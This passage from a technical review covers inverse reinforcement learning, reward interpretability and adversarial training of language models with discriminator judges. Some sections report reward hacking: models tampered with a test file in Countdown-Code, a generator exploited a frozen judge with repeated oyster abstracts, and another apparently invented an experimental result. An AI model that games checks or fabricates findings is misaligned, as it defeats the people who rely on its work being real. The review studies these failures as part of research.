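On ten-by-ten grids, the method recovered simple rewards that Jenner and Gleave had hidden with shaping, even when the shaping was random. It worked much less well on learned rewards. Rewards learned from preferences between pairs of trajectories still looked noisy after conversion. AIRL's rewards were even further from the true reward, and shaping could not make them readable, which suggests that AIRL had learned a wrong reward rather than a disguised version of the right one. In a task where a car has to climb a hill, conversion did make preference-based rewards clearly simpler. Jenner and Gleave judged these results by looking at plots and did not test whether other people understood the plots.

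### Explaining a reward by comparison

*Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (Wehner, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert, 2024) describes a method that shows the user two short stretches of behaviour that start in the same state, with the average reward for each. If driving straight earns 4 and swerving towards the other lane earns 2, the user can guess that the reward discourages swerving. The method searches for pairs that are similar but differ widely in reward, and also favours short, realistic pairs that cover new situations.

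Wehner and colleagues applied this to an AIRL reward for rescuing people from a burning building in a grid world. They tested the explanations on a neural network instead of people. The network learned from 800 pairs described by 46 hand-picked features, then predicted the rewards of unseen behaviour. The correlation between its predictions and the actual rewards was at most 0.60, so the predictions explained at most 36 percent of the variation. The network learned much less from randomly chosen pairs, so the search helped. But a person can't weigh 46 features at once as a network can, so this is weak evidence that the explanations would help people. Wehner and colleagues call for a user study. They also found that the reward often scored similar situations differently, which would make it hard to understand even with a good explanation.

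### Rewards that are readable from the start

Some newer methods learn the reward in a readable form, rather than trying to explain it after training as those earlier methods did. In *GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2025), a language model writes candidate rewards as Python programs. A search keeps the programs that score best on AIRL's discriminator loss, and the language model revises them after seeing the states they got wrong.

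One early program for a grid world gave the full reward of 100 if no matching object was visible, on the assumption that the agent had picked it up. Michaud and colleagues needed saliency maps and hand-made images to find nearly the same mistake, but here it is visible in two lines of commented code. A later version gives no reward in that case. Omissions are harder to notice. For a task that required opening two doors in order, the programs often ignored the order, and a reader would miss the error without knowing that the order mattered. Sapora and colleagues measured how well agents learned from the programs, not how well people understood them. They also say that the approach struggles with images and with states that contain many numbers.

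In *Reconstructing Fraudulent Strategies in Online Payments via Interpretable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, He, Han and colleagues (2026) recovered a reward from real payment fraud at Ant International, a payments company. The reward is a weighted sum of named features, such as switching cards on the same device after a rejection. In one fraud they examined, the largest contributions to the reward came from repeated attempts at the same amount, often at short intervals and with different cards. They turned this pattern into a rule, which matched 3.95 percent of fraudulent payment sequences and 0.25 percent of legitimate ones. If one sequence in a hundred were fraudulent, about one match in seven would be fraud. The company's analysts now see cues based on the reward, but the live trial tested fraud detectors trained on generated sequences, so it doesn't show whether the cues help analysts.

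People can also read a reward and miss that it is wrong. The two-path reward is four numbers, +0.5 in L and G and −0.5 in R and D, and an inspector might approve it because it ranks the goal above the dead end. But an agent trained on it would be indifferent between the paths after the exits swap.

### Measuring the distance from a known reward

When the true reward is known, as in a benchmark, nobody needs to read the learned one. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, introduced a distance called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), which compares two rewards without training a policy:

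1. **Remove the shaping.** To the reward for each step from s to s′, add the average of γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′), where S, S′ and A are randomly drawn states and actions. Shaping adds γΦ(s′) to the reward and subtracts Φ(s). The first term of the average cancels the addition, the second cancels the subtraction, and the third removes any constant.
2. **Correlate.** Calculate the correlation ρ between the two cleaned rewards over a chosen collection of steps, called the coverage distribution. Multiplying either reward by a positive number makes no difference.
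3. **Convert to a distance.** The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2). It is 0 for equivalent rewards, 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for opposites.

The averages include transitions that are impossible in the training environment, so EPIC can distinguish rewards that explain the demonstrations equally well. For rewards that depend only on the state, EPIC's first step leaves the reward of the next state minus a constant. If all five two-path states count equally as next states, a reward of 2 in L has a correlation of −0.25 with the true reward and a distance of 0.79 from it, while the evenly split reward has a distance of 0.47. Agents trained after the swap earn 0.24 with the reward of 2 in L and 1.00 with the evenly split reward.

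Gleave and colleagues also proved that a small distance limits how much return an agent can lose by optimising the wrong reward, even under new dynamics. The limit is usually too loose to be useful. For a grid with 100 cells, four moves, a discount factor of 0.9 and uniform coverage, the loss is guaranteed only to be at most 6.4 million times the product of the distance and the size of the reward.

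### How well distance predicted performance

Gleave and colleagues tested EPIC in PointMaze, the maze from the original AIRL experiments whose wall moves between training and testing. They measured distances between rewards using steps from a random policy and from a mixture of random and expert behaviour. They then trained new policies on each reward in both mazes and measured their returns, where higher is better.

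| Reward | Distance, random steps | Distance, mixed steps | Return, training maze | Return, changed maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.00 | 0.00 | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Regression on the true reward | 0.04 | 0.03 | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| Preferences | 0.07 | 0.06 | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| AIRL, states only | 0.57 | 0.40 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| AIRL, states and actions | 0.78 | 0.89 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
| "Mirage" (made by hand) | 0.02 | 0.40 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

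Distance from the true reward clearly separated the learned rewards that worked in the changed maze from those that didn't. It didn't predict small differences, since the preference-based reward was further from the true reward than the regression one but did better after the change. Both AIRL rewards were far from the true reward, and the one that depended on actions was negatively correlated with it. These results aren't a fair comparison of the algorithms, because regression and preferences used information about the true reward, while AIRL had only demonstrations.

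The policies that AIRL trained alongside its rewards did well in the training maze, with returns of −5.4 and −5.1. New policies trained on the finished rewards failed even in that maze. Gleave and colleagues suggest that the rewards were reasonable only on the steps that AIRL's own policy took, and a new policy takes different steps at first. Fu and colleagues had transferred a state-only AIRL reward almost perfectly in the same kind of maze, so the result depends on details of training.

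Mirage shows how the choice of steps can mislead. It equals the true reward except near one spot behind the wall, where it is higher than at the goal. Random behaviour rarely reaches that spot, so random steps made Mirage look better than any learned reward. Including expert behaviour, which often gets round the wall, revealed the flaw in Mirage.

### Predicting behaviour without the true reward

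Outside benchmarks, the true reward is usually unknown, so people commonly check a learned reward by training a policy on it and watching how the policy behaves. Gleave and colleagues explain that this can lead them to reject a good reward because training went wrong, or to accept a bad one because the test never exposed its errors. For example, a user might prefer A to B and B to C, while the learned reward ranks A first but C above B. The agent correctly goes to A until something blocks the way, and then it goes to C, the worst option.

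Testing a reward on recorded states has similar limits. In GRACE's grid worlds, the learned reward programs ranked every recorded expert state above every negative example. But in a task that required opening the door that matched a key, an agent trained on the learned reward succeeded in 35 percent of runs, while one trained on the true reward succeeded in 79 percent.

*Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) tested whether watching a robot's behaviour helps people correct its reward. Twelve participants gave a robot arm extra demonstrations of carrying a mug under three conditions: with no guidance, after watching the robot act on its current reward, and after the robot named the feature it was unsure about, such as distance from the laptop. On average, the reward improved only when the robot named the feature. The reward's score rose by 0.021 in that condition, on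 a scale where 1 is the full range of true rewards, and fell by 0.016 after watching and 0.018 without guidance.

The effect is small, and some of it may come from how Merker and colleagues processed the data. In the third condition, they weighted the demonstrations on the assumption that people had attended to the named feature. The robot also always named the right feature, which a real system would have to identify. Still, the study suggests that one readable fact about a reward can be more useful than watching the policy.

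### What a discriminator offers an inspector

GAIL's discriminator measures how much behaviour resembles the expert's rather than that of one learner at one point in training. In the two-path example, it scores the left path higher if the learner goes left less often than the expert, the right path higher if the learner goes left more often, and both paths equally if the learner goes left as often as the expert.

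These scores help show what the current learner is doing wrong, but they are a poor record of what the expert wants. If the scores are constant, EPIC can't assign them a distance, because correlation with a constant is undefined.

Scores are more stable when the comparison stays fixed. In *The Alignment Auditor*, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) fitted a reward that scores text from a language model trained to be less toxic higher than text from the original model. This is much like training a discriminator against a learner that never changes. The reward's inputs are a language model's internal features, which people can't read directly, so Bou and colleagues estimated a range of plausible rewards and treated a wide range as a warning.

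Bou and colleagues fitted the reward in five rounds, adding data each time. A model trained on the first-round reward avoided toxic words by repeating itself and breaking off abruptly. Rewards from later rounds reduced toxicity about as much as the true reward did, after the range had narrowed. Bou and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.989 between the reward's uncertainty and how unusual a text is. This correlation is largely built into the method, because the uncertainty of a weighted sum grows as its inputs move away from their average. It shows that uncertainty rises on unfamiliar text, but not that uncertainty is a reliable sign of mistakes on familiar text.

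## What happens when the discriminator is a language model?

Developers often improve a language model's reasoning with reinforcement learning, using a program called a verifier to check each answer by running tests or comparing numbers. No program can check a poem or a grant proposal, but good examples of both are plentiful. A discriminator can replace the verifier. It is trained to distinguish the examples from the model's answers, and its score is the reward. If the discriminator is itself a language model, it can also use what it learned about arithmetic or science in earlier training.

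This setting removes one problem that the two-path example illustrates. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, an action adds a token (a word or part of one), and the dynamics never change. If a whole answer counts as one action, a soft-optimal expert's behaviour determines the reward up to a constant for each prompt, and that constant doesn't matter when training compares only answers to the same prompt. However, the prompts can change, and so can the model in training, which may make mistakes that the discriminator wasn't trained on. There is also little data, usually one example answer per prompt.

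### One round of RAL

Reinforced Adversarial Learning (RAL) uses example answers, called references, as its only training data. Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone*, introduced it in October 2026. (They are a different team from the Bou and colleagues of *The Alignment Auditor*.) A generator plays the part of the policy and a judge that of the discriminator. Both are language models, and each round has five steps:

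1. The generator makes several attempts at each prompt, usually eight. Each attempt consists of reasoning followed by an answer.
2. The judge receives the prompt and one answer, without the reasoning. It outputs a single token, A for a reference or B for a generated answer, and D is the probability it gives to A.
3. Each attempt earns D as its reward, or zero if its format is wrong.
4. The generator shifts towards the attempts that scored above average for their prompt. A penalty keeps it close to the initial model.
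5. The judge trains as an ordinary classifier on the references and the generator's latest answers.

The references contain no reasoning, so the generator has to develop its own.

Step 4 subtracts the average score for the prompt and divides by the standard deviation, so only relative differences matter. If seven attempts score 0.50 and the eighth scores 0.48, the update is the same as if the scores had been 1 and 0. A judge whose scores are nearly equal can therefore still train the generator, provided the differences aren't noise.

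In step 5, the judge skips its update while a running average of its accuracy is above a threshold, which was 0.90 for multiplication and 0.75 for the other tasks. It can skip at most 20 or 50 updates in a row, depending on the task. This gate is meant to stop the judge from improving so quickly that its scores no longer help the generator.

Bou and colleagues chose D itself as the reward because it made training stable. *Right in the Right Way* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2026) gives a theoretical reason for the same choice. D stays between 0 and 1, whereas log-odds have no limit and can make updates erratic. With the best possible discriminator, the generator's average reward is also ½ − Δ/4, where Δ is the Vincze–Le Cam divergence, which is zero when the two distributions match. The actual updates don't exactly follow the gradient of this divergence, because they treat D as fixed. Following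 it exactly would require a reward of D², which ranks answers in the same order.

### Matching a verifier without training on one

Bou and colleagues first tested RAL on three tasks with a verifier. They used the verifier to measure RAL's results but not to train it. The first task was multiplying two four-digit numbers. In the second, Countdown-Code, the model combines three or four numbers to reach a target number and writes the expression in a program file, next to a test file that it can tamper with. The third was working out a molecule's formula from SMILES, a text code for its structure. Scores are accuracies, except that a well-formed wrong answer in Countdown-Code scores 0.2.

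| Training method | Multiplication | Countdown-Code | Molecular formulas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning on the references | 0.005 | 0.449 | 0.945 |
| Verifier | 0.938 | 0.858 | 0.679 |
| Verifier and judge combined | 0.925 | 0.854 | 0.776 |
| RAL, judge the same size as the generator | 0.861 | 0.718 | 0.773 |
| RAL, larger judge | 0.949 | 0.878 | 0.816 |

On the first two tasks, RAL's lead over the verifier is within the margin of error, and RAL was trained for longer. Its lead on molecular formulas is clear. Bou and colleagues suggest that a right-or-wrong reward gives no learning signal when all eight attempts at a prompt are wrong, whereas a judge can still rank them.

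Supervised fine-tuning, the language-model version of behavioural cloning, was the best method on formulas but almost completely failed at multiplication, scoring 0.005. Bou and colleagues tested the fine-tuned models without a reasoning step, so that score mainly shows that a small model can't multiply four-digit numbers without working through intermediate steps. Formulas seem to need less explicit working.

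Judge size mattered on every task. On multiplication, a judge with 4 billion parameters raised the accuracy of a 0.6-billion-parameter generator from 0.861 to 0.949. On Countdown-Code, smaller judges stopped helping or made the generator worse. Only the largest judge, with 32 billion parameters, overtook the verifier, after about 4,000 steps.

RAL had help that might not be available on a task without a verifier. The reported scores come from the checkpoint that did best on the test problems, which takes a verifier to find. The judge's instructions for multiplication also described a reference as an "exact-product reference". For Countdown-Code, they included the rules for a valid solution and whether the generator had changed the test file. The judge therefore didn't have to work out what made an answer right from the references alone.

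### A judge with 50 percent accuracy

As the multiplication generator improved, the judge's accuracy fell towards 0.5, but its scores still tended to be lower for answers further from the correct product. A judge can have an accuracy near 0.5 without giving every answer a D near 0.5, so this result doesn't necessarily contradict the argument that a converged discriminator outputs 0.5 everywhere and is therefore uninformative.

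Suppose every reference answer is right and the generator is right 95 percent of the time. The best discriminator then gives right answers D = 1/(1 + 0.95) ≈ 0.51 and wrong answers D = 0. It separates right answers from wrong ones perfectly, but it classifies only 52.5 percent of a balanced set of reference and generated answers correctly, because it can't distinguish a generated right answer from a reference.

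In the two-path example, the signal fades because the expert also goes right sometimes. But a wrong product never appears among the references, so its ideal score stays at zero no matter how rarely the generator produces one. New data would leave the scores of wrong answers unconstrained only if the generator stopped making mistakes entirely. Those scores would then depend on what the judge had learned earlier.

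The result shows that low accuracy is a poor test of whether a discriminator is uninformative. It doesn't refute the original argument, because that argument assumes the generator matches the expert exactly, and this generator hadn't reached that point.

The correlation also does not show that the judge had recovered the task's reward. An ideal judge would score all wrong answers zero, whether off by one or by a million. The judge's scores probably reflected the size of the error because it had to respond in one token, without intermediate steps, and a product of the wrong magnitude is easier to reject than one with a single wrong digit in the middle. Some of the correlation may also come from the difference between right and wrong answers, or from the judge's knowledge of multiplication before training.

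On Countdown-Code, the judge's accuracy stayed above 0.5. Many of these puzzles have several solutions, and the references, which GPT-5.5 wrote, may over-represent some of them. A judge could then give a correct solution a low score because it didn't look like GPT-5.5's.

### Abstracts and grant proposals

Bou and colleagues then tested RAL on writing, where no verifier exists. They asked a generator for a plausible research abstract without naming a field, while all 5,000 references were biomedical. After training with RAL, almost all the generated abstracts were biomedical, and they were about as varied as before training.

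For comparison, they trained another generator on the judgments of Claude Haiku 4.5, a general-purpose model that they left unchanged. They showed Haiku a real abstract beside each generated one and told it that the real ones were biomedical. The generator's reward rose throughout training, but 125 of its 128 final abstracts were about microplastics in Pacific oysters, an ecology topic rather than a biomedical one. Haiku kept misclassifying abstracts on this topic as real, and because it was not being trained, the error was never corrected.

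The hardest test was writing the abstract of a US National Institutes of Health grant proposal from its title. The generator had 32 billion parameters and the judge 235 billion. Evaluators saw the real and generated abstracts side by side and had to pick out the generated one. The table gives the share of comparisons in which they chose wrongly, so 50 percent would mean they couldn't tell them apart.

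| Generator | Five language models | Human experts |
|---|---|---|
| RAL | 35% | 55% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1% | 37% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | 27% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0% | 21% |

The human experts all had or were studying for a biomedical PhD. The generator had fooled them 44 percent of the time before RAL training, so it already had much of its lead over the other models. Its success rate against the language models rose much more, from at most 4 percent to 35 percent.

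These figures measure how closely the generated proposals resemble real ones, not their scientific quality. One abstract that fooled all five models and most of the experts reports that a new kidney treatment worked better in mice than the leading drug candidate. The generator was given only a title, so it either invented this result or recalled it from its earlier training. Real proposals cite preliminary results, and the judge had no way to check whether the generated results were true.

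### A reward for reasoning steps

Developers can discard the RAL judge after training. In *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025) instead aimed to learn a reusable reward. Their method, R-AIRL, needs demonstrations that include the expert's reasoning. A critic scores that reasoning at every token, at intervals or only at the end, and the reward is the critic's log-odds. Unlike AIRL's discriminator, this critic doesn't contain the policy's own probabilities.

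The critic also learns from different labels. Its positive examples are the expert's reasoning and any attempt by the learner that reaches the expert's final answer. Its negative examples are the learner's other attempts and copies of the expert's reasoning with deliberate errors, such as a changed number. The critic therefore learns to distinguish good reasoning from bad, rather than the expert from the learner. Its scores need not become uniform when the learner succeeds, because the corrupted copies still provide negative examples.

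The choice of labels made a large difference. A small model solved 31 percent of school maths problems when Fanconi and colleagues labelled attempts only by who wrote them, and 56 percent when they also used agreement with the expert's answer. The correlation between reward and correctness rose from 0.18 to 0.47, and to 0.54 with the corrupted copies.

The method compares final answers with the expert's, which is much the same as what a verifier does on these tasks, although Fanconi and colleagues describe it as needing no external verifier. Training directly on the correctness of the answer worked better than R-AIRL in all nine combinations of model and dataset, by 1 to 5 percentage points. R-AIRL beat supervised fine-tuning in seven of the nine, taking the best of its three scoring frequencies each time. Scoring every token was the least reliable option. On the maths problems, one model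 reached 38 percent with every token scored and 86 percent with only the end scored.

After training, they used the reward to choose the best of 16 attempts at each question. This beat a random choice in 26 of 27 settings. The largest gain was 17.4 points, for a model that had reached only 38 percent. When the same model had reached 86 percent, the gain was 3 points.

The reward also transferred to other tasks and models. Fanconi and colleagues used rewards trained with two models to rank a third model's attempts, and accuracy rose by 1.9 to 13 points in all 18 combinations of reward and task. Rewards trained on medical questions helped with maths problems as much as those trained on maths. The rewards may reflect general signs of careful reasoning rather than knowledge of either subject.

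The third use was to find mistakes. Fanconi and colleagues put a single error into correct reasoning and looked for the sharpest fall in reward. In the best result, this fall was within seven tokens of the error in 86.1 percent of cases, but chance would give 56 percent. A stricter test is more convincing, because the fall was within one token of the error in 65.8 percent of cases, compared with 12 percent by chance. Both tests used the kinds of error that the critic had trained on, so natural mistakes may be harder to find.

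### What each discriminator receives

Three related methods set up the discriminator differently. *Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) presents RARO, which uses one model as both policy and critic. *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Ye, Dong and colleagues, 2025) presents GAD, which trains a small model to imitate a larger one when only the larger one's text is available. VARL, from Damani and colleagues, adds a discriminator to an existing verifier.

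| Method | What the discriminator receives | Verifier in training? |
|---|---|---|
| RAL | A prompt and one answer | No |
| R-AIRL | A prompt and an attempt, including its reasoning | No, but labels depend on matching the expert's answer |
| RARO | A question with the expert's and the policy's answers side by side | No |
| GAD | A prompt and one response, from the teacher or the student | No |
| VARL | A prompt and selected features of the output | Yes |

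Cai and colleagues began with a critic that judged one answer at a time. They derived it from maximum likelihood, and its update has the same form as the one in maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning. They dropped it because, once the policy matches the expert, the critic can't tell their answers apart, so its judgments are random and the rewards are noisy.

RARO's critic can also declare a tie. In one setting, it receives a reward of 1 for identifying the expert's answer and 0.55 for a tie. Guessing earns 0.5 on average, so a tie is the better choice when the critic can't tell the answers apart. This removes the noise from guessing, but a critic that always calls a tie still gives every answer the same reward. In practice, both the paired comparison and the tie option helped. On a set of difficult maths problems, a model with 1.5 billion parameters scored 41.3 percent, compared with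 36.9 percent without the paired comparison and 38.6 percent without ties. With 7 billion parameters, RARO scored 57.5 percent, compared with 49.3 percent for the best alternative without a verifier and 66.2 percent for training with a verifier. With GPT-5 as the judge, RARO's poems beat human experts' poems in 25 percent of comparisons, compared with 5.9 percent for supervised fine-tuning.

GAD trains its discriminator to score the teacher's response above the student's. GPT-4o gave a student with 14 billion parameters an average rating of 52.1, slightly above the 51.7 for its teacher, GPT-5-Chat, and the 50.6 for supervised fine-tuning. Unlike in RAL, a larger discriminator didn't help. When a student with 3 billion parameters was trained against a discriminator with 7 billion instead of 3 billion, its rating fell from 48.9 to 47.8. Ye and colleagues conclude that the student and discriminator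 need to be evenly matched. RAL can use a much stronger judge, perhaps because of its gate, and its tasks also depend more on the judge's ability to recognise a right answer.

VARL multiplies the discriminator's output, D, by the verifier's verdict, so a wrong answer gets no reward. The discriminator trains only on outputs that pass the verifier, so it learns style. In a bug-fixing test, accuracy rose from 50 to 65 percent and the corrections stayed as small as those people make, whereas a model trained on the verifier alone tended to rewrite whole programs. For stories, Damani and colleagues gave the discriminator summaries, because it relied heavily on length when given the full text. The share of stories that another language model preferred to a human's rose from 2 to 22 percent.

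Another experiment used a version of Countdown-Code in which a model could fool the verifier by changing the test file. Training on the verifier alone led to cheating in more than 96 percent of cases, and VARL reduced this to 1 percent. Because 10 percent of the demonstrations contained cheating, a model that imitated them perfectly would have cheated more often than the one trained with VARL.

Damani and colleagues also trained on the discriminator's score alone, which didn't improve bug-fixing accuracy. They concluded that style is easier than correctness to learn from examples. RAL's results suggest this isn't always true. The bug-fixing run lasted only about 170 updates, with a discriminator the same size as the generator, whereas RAL trained for thousands of steps and did best with larger judges.

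### Training a new model on a finished judge

The most direct test of whether the discriminator contains a usable reward would be to freeze it at the end of adversarial training and train a new model on it. None of the five papers includes this test.

In the closest test, Ye and colleagues fine-tuned a student on the teacher's responses, then trained a discriminator on the student's output without updating the student. They then froze the discriminator and used it as the reward to train the same student further. After about 300 steps, the student wrote responses of up to 1,300 tokens, while the teacher averaged about 330. GAD, which kept updating its discriminator, remained stable for thousands of steps. But the frozen discriminator was trained on output from only one fixed student, so it may have been easier to exploit than one from the end of a full adversarial run.

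R-AIRL's reward and RARO's critic were both useful for choosing among finished answers. In a knockout tournament among 16 attempts, RARO's critic raised the 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 41.3 to 53.6 percent. This test is easier than training because a choice among 16 attempts can exploit only the reward errors those attempts expose, while training can find new ones over thousands of steps. Cai and colleagues also found that the critic could select very different answers at different points in training, so the result of a freeze test might depend on when training stopped.

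A fresh model would also start by making mistakes that the judge last encountered thousands of steps earlier. RAL's grant-proposal judge may handle these mistakes best, because it kept training on stored samples of the generator's earlier outputs. Its accuracy on those samples stayed high even when it was misclassifying new abstracts.

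## Where do researchers draw the line, and on what grounds?

Researchers agree on most of what GAIL and AIRL compute, but not on which methods count as inverse reinforcement learning. They use at least five criteria, often without stating them, and most of the methods described so far meet some of these criteria but not others. GAIL, for example, meets one of the five.

### How papers classify GAIL and AIRL

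Fu and colleagues draw the sharpest line around inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), but they don't always keep to it. They call AIRL "a true IRL algorithm" and deny that GAIL is one, yet their introduction says that "GAIL and other IRL methods" fail to generalise. They also describe IRL as a form of imitation learning, so they don't treat the two terms as mutually exclusive.

Several recent papers place adversarial imitation inside inverse reinforcement learning. *FM-IRL* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) does so explicitly and lists GAIL, AIRL and three other adversarial methods as its inverse reinforcement learning baselines. Cai and colleagues define inverse reinforcement learning as recovering a reward for which the expert is nearly optimal, then call GAIL an application of it, although GAIL is not guaranteed to recover such a reward. Bou and colleagues put GAIL and AIRL under inverse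 reinforcement learning when they review earlier work, but cite both as adversarial imitation learning when they explain their own method.

Surveys are no more consistent. One table in Sun and van der Schaar (2025), *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, gives GAIL as an example of imitation and AIRL as one of inverse reinforcement learning, but a later table labels both "Adversarial IRL methods". *Towards Sample-Efficiency and Generalization of Transfer and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) traces adversarial inverse reinforcement learning back to GAIL and presents AIRL as a remedy for GAIL's trouble with changing dynamics. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, lists GAIL, AIRL and IQ-Learn as modern inverse reinforcement learning methods. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls AIRL "adversarial reward learning".

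The economics survey *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* lists GAIL among the adversarial methods for inverse reinforcement learning, and credits AIRL with recovering a reward that can be reused in other environments. But it compares inverse reinforcement learning to structural econometrics, which infers people's preferences, and compares imitation to reduced-form econometrics, which only summarises their behaviour. By that comparison, GAIL belongs with imitation.

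### What the authors wanted to learn

Fu and colleagues draw the line by what a method's designers aim to do, writing that GAIL is not an algorithm that "seeks to recover reward functions". The best argument for this test is that aims shape how people design and evaluate a method. *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026), for example, learns from demonstrators of unknown skill and trains a scoring model that acts as a reward, but states that its objective is "not reward recovery or transfer". Readers therefore know not to assume that the scores are fit for reuse.

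However, different people can run the same algorithm for different reasons. The economics survey mentions a project that applied AIRL to taxi journeys in Shanghai to match observed routes, not to predict behaviour under new conditions. If the researchers' aim decided the label, AIRL would be reward recovery in Fu and colleagues' maze and imitation in the Shanghai project.

### What training optimises

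The equivalence theorems of 2016 support classifying methods by the policies they produce, regardless of what their designers intended. GAIL with an entropy bonus produces the same policy as one form of reward recovery, so one can argue that it solves the same problem.

AIRL fits this test less neatly than GAIL, which therefore has a better claim to the name. *Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes AIRL as minimising the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the learner's visits and the expert's, so it is closely related to GAIL. Gleave and Toyer call AIRL an approximation to maximum causal entropy inverse reinforcement learning. They add that its loss is an undiscounted sum, so the theory must assume that every run eventually ends. Arenz and Neumann dispute the link to maximum causal entropy altogether.

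Behavioural cloning is hard to classify. Any policy π that gives every action nonzero probability is soft-optimal for at least one reward, log π. So if neither the reward nor the policy is restricted, finding the reward that makes the expert's actions most probable is the same problem as finding the policy that does so. On this reasoning, cloning would count as inverse reinforcement learning even though it never computes a reward, and Sun and van der Schaar list it beside AIRL as an example.

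### What the discriminator contains

Fu and colleagues also exclude GAIL for a technical reason: its discriminator has no special structure from which to recover a reward. The distinction depends on whether the discriminator contains a separate score, f. It can't depend on a flat output, because AIRL's discriminator also ends at 0.5 everywhere. The criterion is easy to apply because anyone can check the discriminator's structure in the code.

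It works poorly for AIRL when the reward may depend on actions, because f can then reproduce the expert's policy. Although its name suggests a portable reward, *Hybrid-AIRL* (2025) lets the reward depend on actions because the state-only form needs the actual next state, which is often unavailable when the learner works from recordings or sees only part of the state.

Researchers can use an action-dependent reward if they know something else about the task. The economics survey describes a 2026 study by Lee and colleagues, who applied AIRL to people reading serialised fiction. Readers can always stop, and the researchers assumed that stopping gives zero reward, both immediately and later. This assumption determines AIRL's shaping function h. For the stopping action, f equals −h, and at the optimum it also equals the log-probability of stopping. If one reader in five stops at an episode, h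 there is −log 0.2 = 1.61. Once they know h, researchers can calculate the reward for reading on by subtraction. Lee and colleagues used such rewards to predict how readers would respond to new pricing. Whether those predictions are right depends on the assumption about stopping, which researchers cannot confirm from the discriminator.

### What remains after training

Sun and van der Schaar explicitly distinguish the two by whether the method learns a reward model. They say imitation reproduces the expert's behaviour directly, while inverse reinforcement learning produces a reward that leads to that behaviour when maximised. The practical argument for this distinction is that a reward has uses beyond training one policy. Fanconi and colleagues, for instance, kept R-AIRL's reward to rank answers and find mistakes, even though their critic is a plain classifier without AIRL's policy term.

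But Sun and van der Schaar also count direct preference optimisation as inverse reinforcement learning. That method trains a language model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without building a separate reward model. They include it because it infers people's preferences, which is a different criterion.

Users can also save a discriminator. According to the *Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning (AIRL)* page in the documentation for the imitation software library, GAIL and AIRL share a base class that requires each algorithm to define a reward for training policies after the adversarial phase. The page also states that AIRL, "unlike GAIL", recovers a reward function that generalises better to changed dynamics. A GAIL user could therefore save a reward that is nearly constant.

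### What a new policy learns from the reward

The strictest test is to train a new policy on the finished reward and see whether it behaves well. Many people want a reward for this purpose, and a method can clearly fail the test. *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching* (2026) evaluates its rewards partly this way, by using them for control in mazes and a simulated kitchen. For two higher-dimensional tasks, it checks only whether the reward distinguishes good trajectories from poor ones. This second test is easier, because an ordinary discriminator trained against a bad learner might also pass it.

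Whether a reward passes this test depends on the environment in which the new policy is trained. In the original two-path environment, even a behavioral clone's log-probabilities would pass. When the exits are swapped, those log-probabilities fail, but so does the reward that the maximum entropy method finds when it starts from zero. Few people would conclude from this failure that maximum entropy is not inverse reinforcement learning.

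Results also vary between implementations, as the conflicting maze results for state-only AIRL show. Re-optimisation therefore works well for judging a particular reward but poorly for classifying an algorithm.

### The criteria applied

The table shows whether each method counts as explicit reward recovery under each criterion. The dynamics never change for the language-model methods, so for them the last column refers to training a new model on the finished reward.

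| Method | Did the authors want a reward? | Same objective as reward recovery? | Does the discriminator hold a separate reward? | Is the reward kept for reuse? | Does a new policy do well in changed conditions? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature matching | Partly | Yes | No discriminator | No | Not guaranteed |
| Maximum entropy | Yes | Yes | No discriminator | Yes | Depends on the demonstrations |
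| GAIL | No | Yes, with an entropy bonus | No | Usually not | Poorly in one test |
| AIRL, states only | Yes | Disputed | Yes | Yes | Sometimes |
| AIRL, states and actions | Partly | Disputed | Yes, but it can restate the policy | Sometimes | Not without further assumptions |
| IQ-Learn | Partly | Yes | No discriminator | Yes, computed from Q | Not reliably |
| R-AIRL | Yes | Partly | No | Yes | Untested |
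| RAL | No | Partly | No | No | Untested |

R-AIRL and RAL only partly share the usual min-max objective. Fanconi and colleagues state it but train the critic on different labels, and RAL adds a penalty for departing from the initial model.

Feature matching is the hardest case for anyone who wants to exclude GAIL from inverse reinforcement learning. Fu and colleagues list Abbeel and Ng's feature-matching algorithm among earlier approaches to inverse reinforcement learning, although its guarantee covers only the policy. If GAIL is excluded because it outputs a policy, feature matching should be excluded too. Abbeel and Ng's algorithm also computes readable reward weights along the way, which could be a reason to treat it differently, but those weights need not explain the expert's behaviour.

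Of the two methods named after AIRL, R-AIRL learns a reusable reward without using AIRL's discriminator, while action-dependent AIRL uses the discriminator but does not learn a portable reward.

### Fair baselines and reasonable expectations

How researchers classify GAIL affects which comparisons they run. Fu and colleagues held that GAIL had no usable reward, so they tested its policy unchanged. Someone who regarded GAIL as inverse reinforcement learning would have wanted them to train a new policy on its discriminator.

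The broader definition had the opposite effect for Wan and colleagues. All five of their inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) baselines are adversarial, and their main comparison plots success or return during training. They say this shows their method's advantages "within the IRL paradigm". The comparison is a reasonable test of imitation, but a reader who takes IRL to mean reward recovery would also expect maximum entropy IRL or f-IRL among the baselines, and a new policy trained on the finished reward.

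The phrase "learned reward" creates similar confusion. It can mean a signal that guides one training run, a score for ranking answers, evidence of what the expert wanted, or an objective for training a new policy elsewhere. For example, Fanconi and colleagues' requirements for a useful reasoning reward do not include using the finished reward to train a new model.

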